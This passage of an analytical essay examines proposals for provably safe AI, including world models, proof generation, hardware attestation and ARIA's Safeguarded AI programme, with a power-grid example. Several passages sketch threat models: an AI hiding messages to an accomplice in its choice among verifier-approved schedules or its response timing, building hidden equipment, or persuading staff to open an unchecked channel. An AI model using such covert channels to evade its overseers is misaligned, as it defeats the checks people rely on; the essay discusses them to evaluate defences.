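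This is a much better idea than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA by gene editing. Ammann acknowledges that the test would reject some useful gene therapies and that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current technology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands on biology to asking for a thousand years of progress.

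A model can also allow for so many possibilities that it is useless. If one generator fails, the town can meet a demand of at most 140 megawatts, 100 from the line and 40 from the other generator. A model that allowed for a demand of 200 megawatts would be more likely to be correct, but the verifier would reject every schedule. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models of complicated settings that are both reliably correct and informative enough to use.

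Human behaviour makes this problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow for a range of things people might do, without predicting which. This works for a pedestrian, whose running speed is limited, but it works badly for someone reading an email, who might do almost anything next. If the model allows for every possible reaction, no email will pass the safety check.

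Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good world models must be possible too. But the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might try, while the AI needs to predict the results of only one, which it can adjust along the way.

They would also include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

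(1 − ε)ⁿ

A scheduler that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε, the bound on the chance of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year is about 90%. If ε is one in 10,000, that probability is 97% for a day but close to zero for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system's approval expire after a fixed time, which makes each proof easier. But renewing the same approval every day does not improve the guarantee for the year unless someone corrects the model in between.

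Engineers also have to find out what ε is. To be 95% confident from past records alone that ε is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million steps without an error. That would take the scheduler more than 28 years, and the result would apply only if the future resembled the past.

### Finding the proofs

Proofs about software used to be extremely laborious. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or about one person-year for every 340 lines.

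Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon do this work. Dickson agreed that AI would help find proofs, but expected it to be a major help against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. The prediction about proofs has held up well. Ammann's letter cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 software specifications, for which ordinary AI models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded 82% of the time in one of the three proof languages tested, but only 44% and 27% in the others. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

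AI had already shown the same skill in mathematics. According to Ammann's letter, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system verifying the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. Omohundro answers this kind of concern by arguing that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design the ones they use to be easy to verify. This helps more with new software than with existing language models. He accepts that proofs about such models are unlikely to be practical, so he would check their proposed actions instead.

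Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. This is right in principle for a finite computer, because checking every state would prove any property that holds in all of them. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so a safe system may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

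Making proofs easier to produce does not improve the specification or the world model. The zlib theorem is useful, but it would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. For the town, an AI system could prove a million schedules safe for demand up to 130 megawatts. But if demand reached 145 megawatts on a hot day and a generator failed, a schedule of 30 megawatts from each generator would still put 115 megawatts on the line. AI may also help by drafting models and looking for cases they miss, but people would still need to judge whether the models match the world. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) predicts that trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proof work.

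### Matching the machine to the proof

A DNA synthesiser might come with a valid proof that it cannot make smallpox, but Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the proof describes that particular machine, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson therefore expects any such guarantee to require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

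Ammann suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular device. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that erase a device's secret keys when someone tampers with it. They acknowledge that this could help an attacker who only wants to disable the device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

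An AI system might also send messages through actions that the verifier approves. If 1,024 schedules are safe, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The town could ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for ties, so that the AI could only give that schedule or decline to answer. One commenter pointed out that the AI's response time could still carry a message.

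These measures might work for one type of machine, but Tegmark and Omohundro's full plan requires them on all sufficiently powerful hardware under a global standard. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro replied that the issue was "potentially huge", and that his long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure.

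### Fuel, steel and people

The TRIGA calculation needs only a few measured constants, such as the reactivity the fuel loses per degree. These constants change as the fuel ages, but engineers can measure the change and use the worst value. A model of human society has no constants that are as well established. For example, the share of people who believe a false message depends on who sends it, what else they have read and whether similar messages have fooled them before.

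Omohundro argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineering models are based on those laws. Others in the discussion replied that engineers mostly rely on measurements of the materials and machines they work with, because calculating everything from particle physics is impractical. Even if the laws are complete, they do not provide a usable model of an election.

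Dalrymple and colleagues draw an encouraging comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4%. However, engineers can test a steel beam, and their calculations will not change how it behaves, though they might change how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a self-driving car's safety record could become misleading if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

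A general AI system could also change people's behaviour deliberately, much as the controller could close the heated room's vent, but in this case nobody knows the worst value the system could produce.

### What ARIA has funded

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. One defender of the approach replied that it was new and that projects already under way would test it. Many of these projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme started in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has since taken over.

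The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 on the theory of world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine more teams working on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

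AI then improved faster than the programme's designers had expected. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the money into tools that help people and AI systems write models and check proofs.

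ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the original plan wrongly assumed that the most dangerous AI models might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with its software. Eight new projects share £22 million, and their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

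The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA's account of that work includes no measured improvement in safety. The new cybersecurity projects should be a harder test, because an independent red team will attack the software in every eight-week cycle.

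The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme that built verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including some for a manned helicopter. Ammann's letter reports that expert attackers could not break the software. This supports using proofs to secure software, but HACMS did not test a world model that includes people or a gatekeeper for a general AI system.

### Are narrow domains enough?

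Ammann argues that guarantees for electricity grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems would bring much of the benefit. Each application would be narrow, but engineers could use the same method in many fields. Protecting critical infrastructure would also make it harder for hostile people or AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

The argument for provable limits is convincing when the verified system is itself the target of an attack. A firewall with a correct proof protects a power station from every message that can arrive over the network, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This limit on network attacks holds however the controller behaves, but it does not stop an AI system from persuading an employee to open a different channel.

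The argument is weaker for limiting general AI systems. People want such systems partly for open-ended work, including conversation, which Ammann leaves out. A company could use a verified system to run its grid and an ordinary agent to answer its email, and the proof would not cover the agent. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the narrow approach could cover. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible.

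Narrow guarantees can also conflict. Suppose a second AI system in the town charges 3,000 electric cars, at 7 kilowatts each, whenever power is cheapest. Its verifier checks that no battery overheats. If all the cars start charging at once, they add 21 megawatts of demand that the grid's model does not include. Total demand could reach 151 megawatts, and if a generator failed, the line would have to carry 121, even though both verifiers had worked correctly. To prevent the overload, engineers would need a shared model of the grid and the cars, and they would have to extend it whenever another large user of electricity started to adjust its demand automatically.
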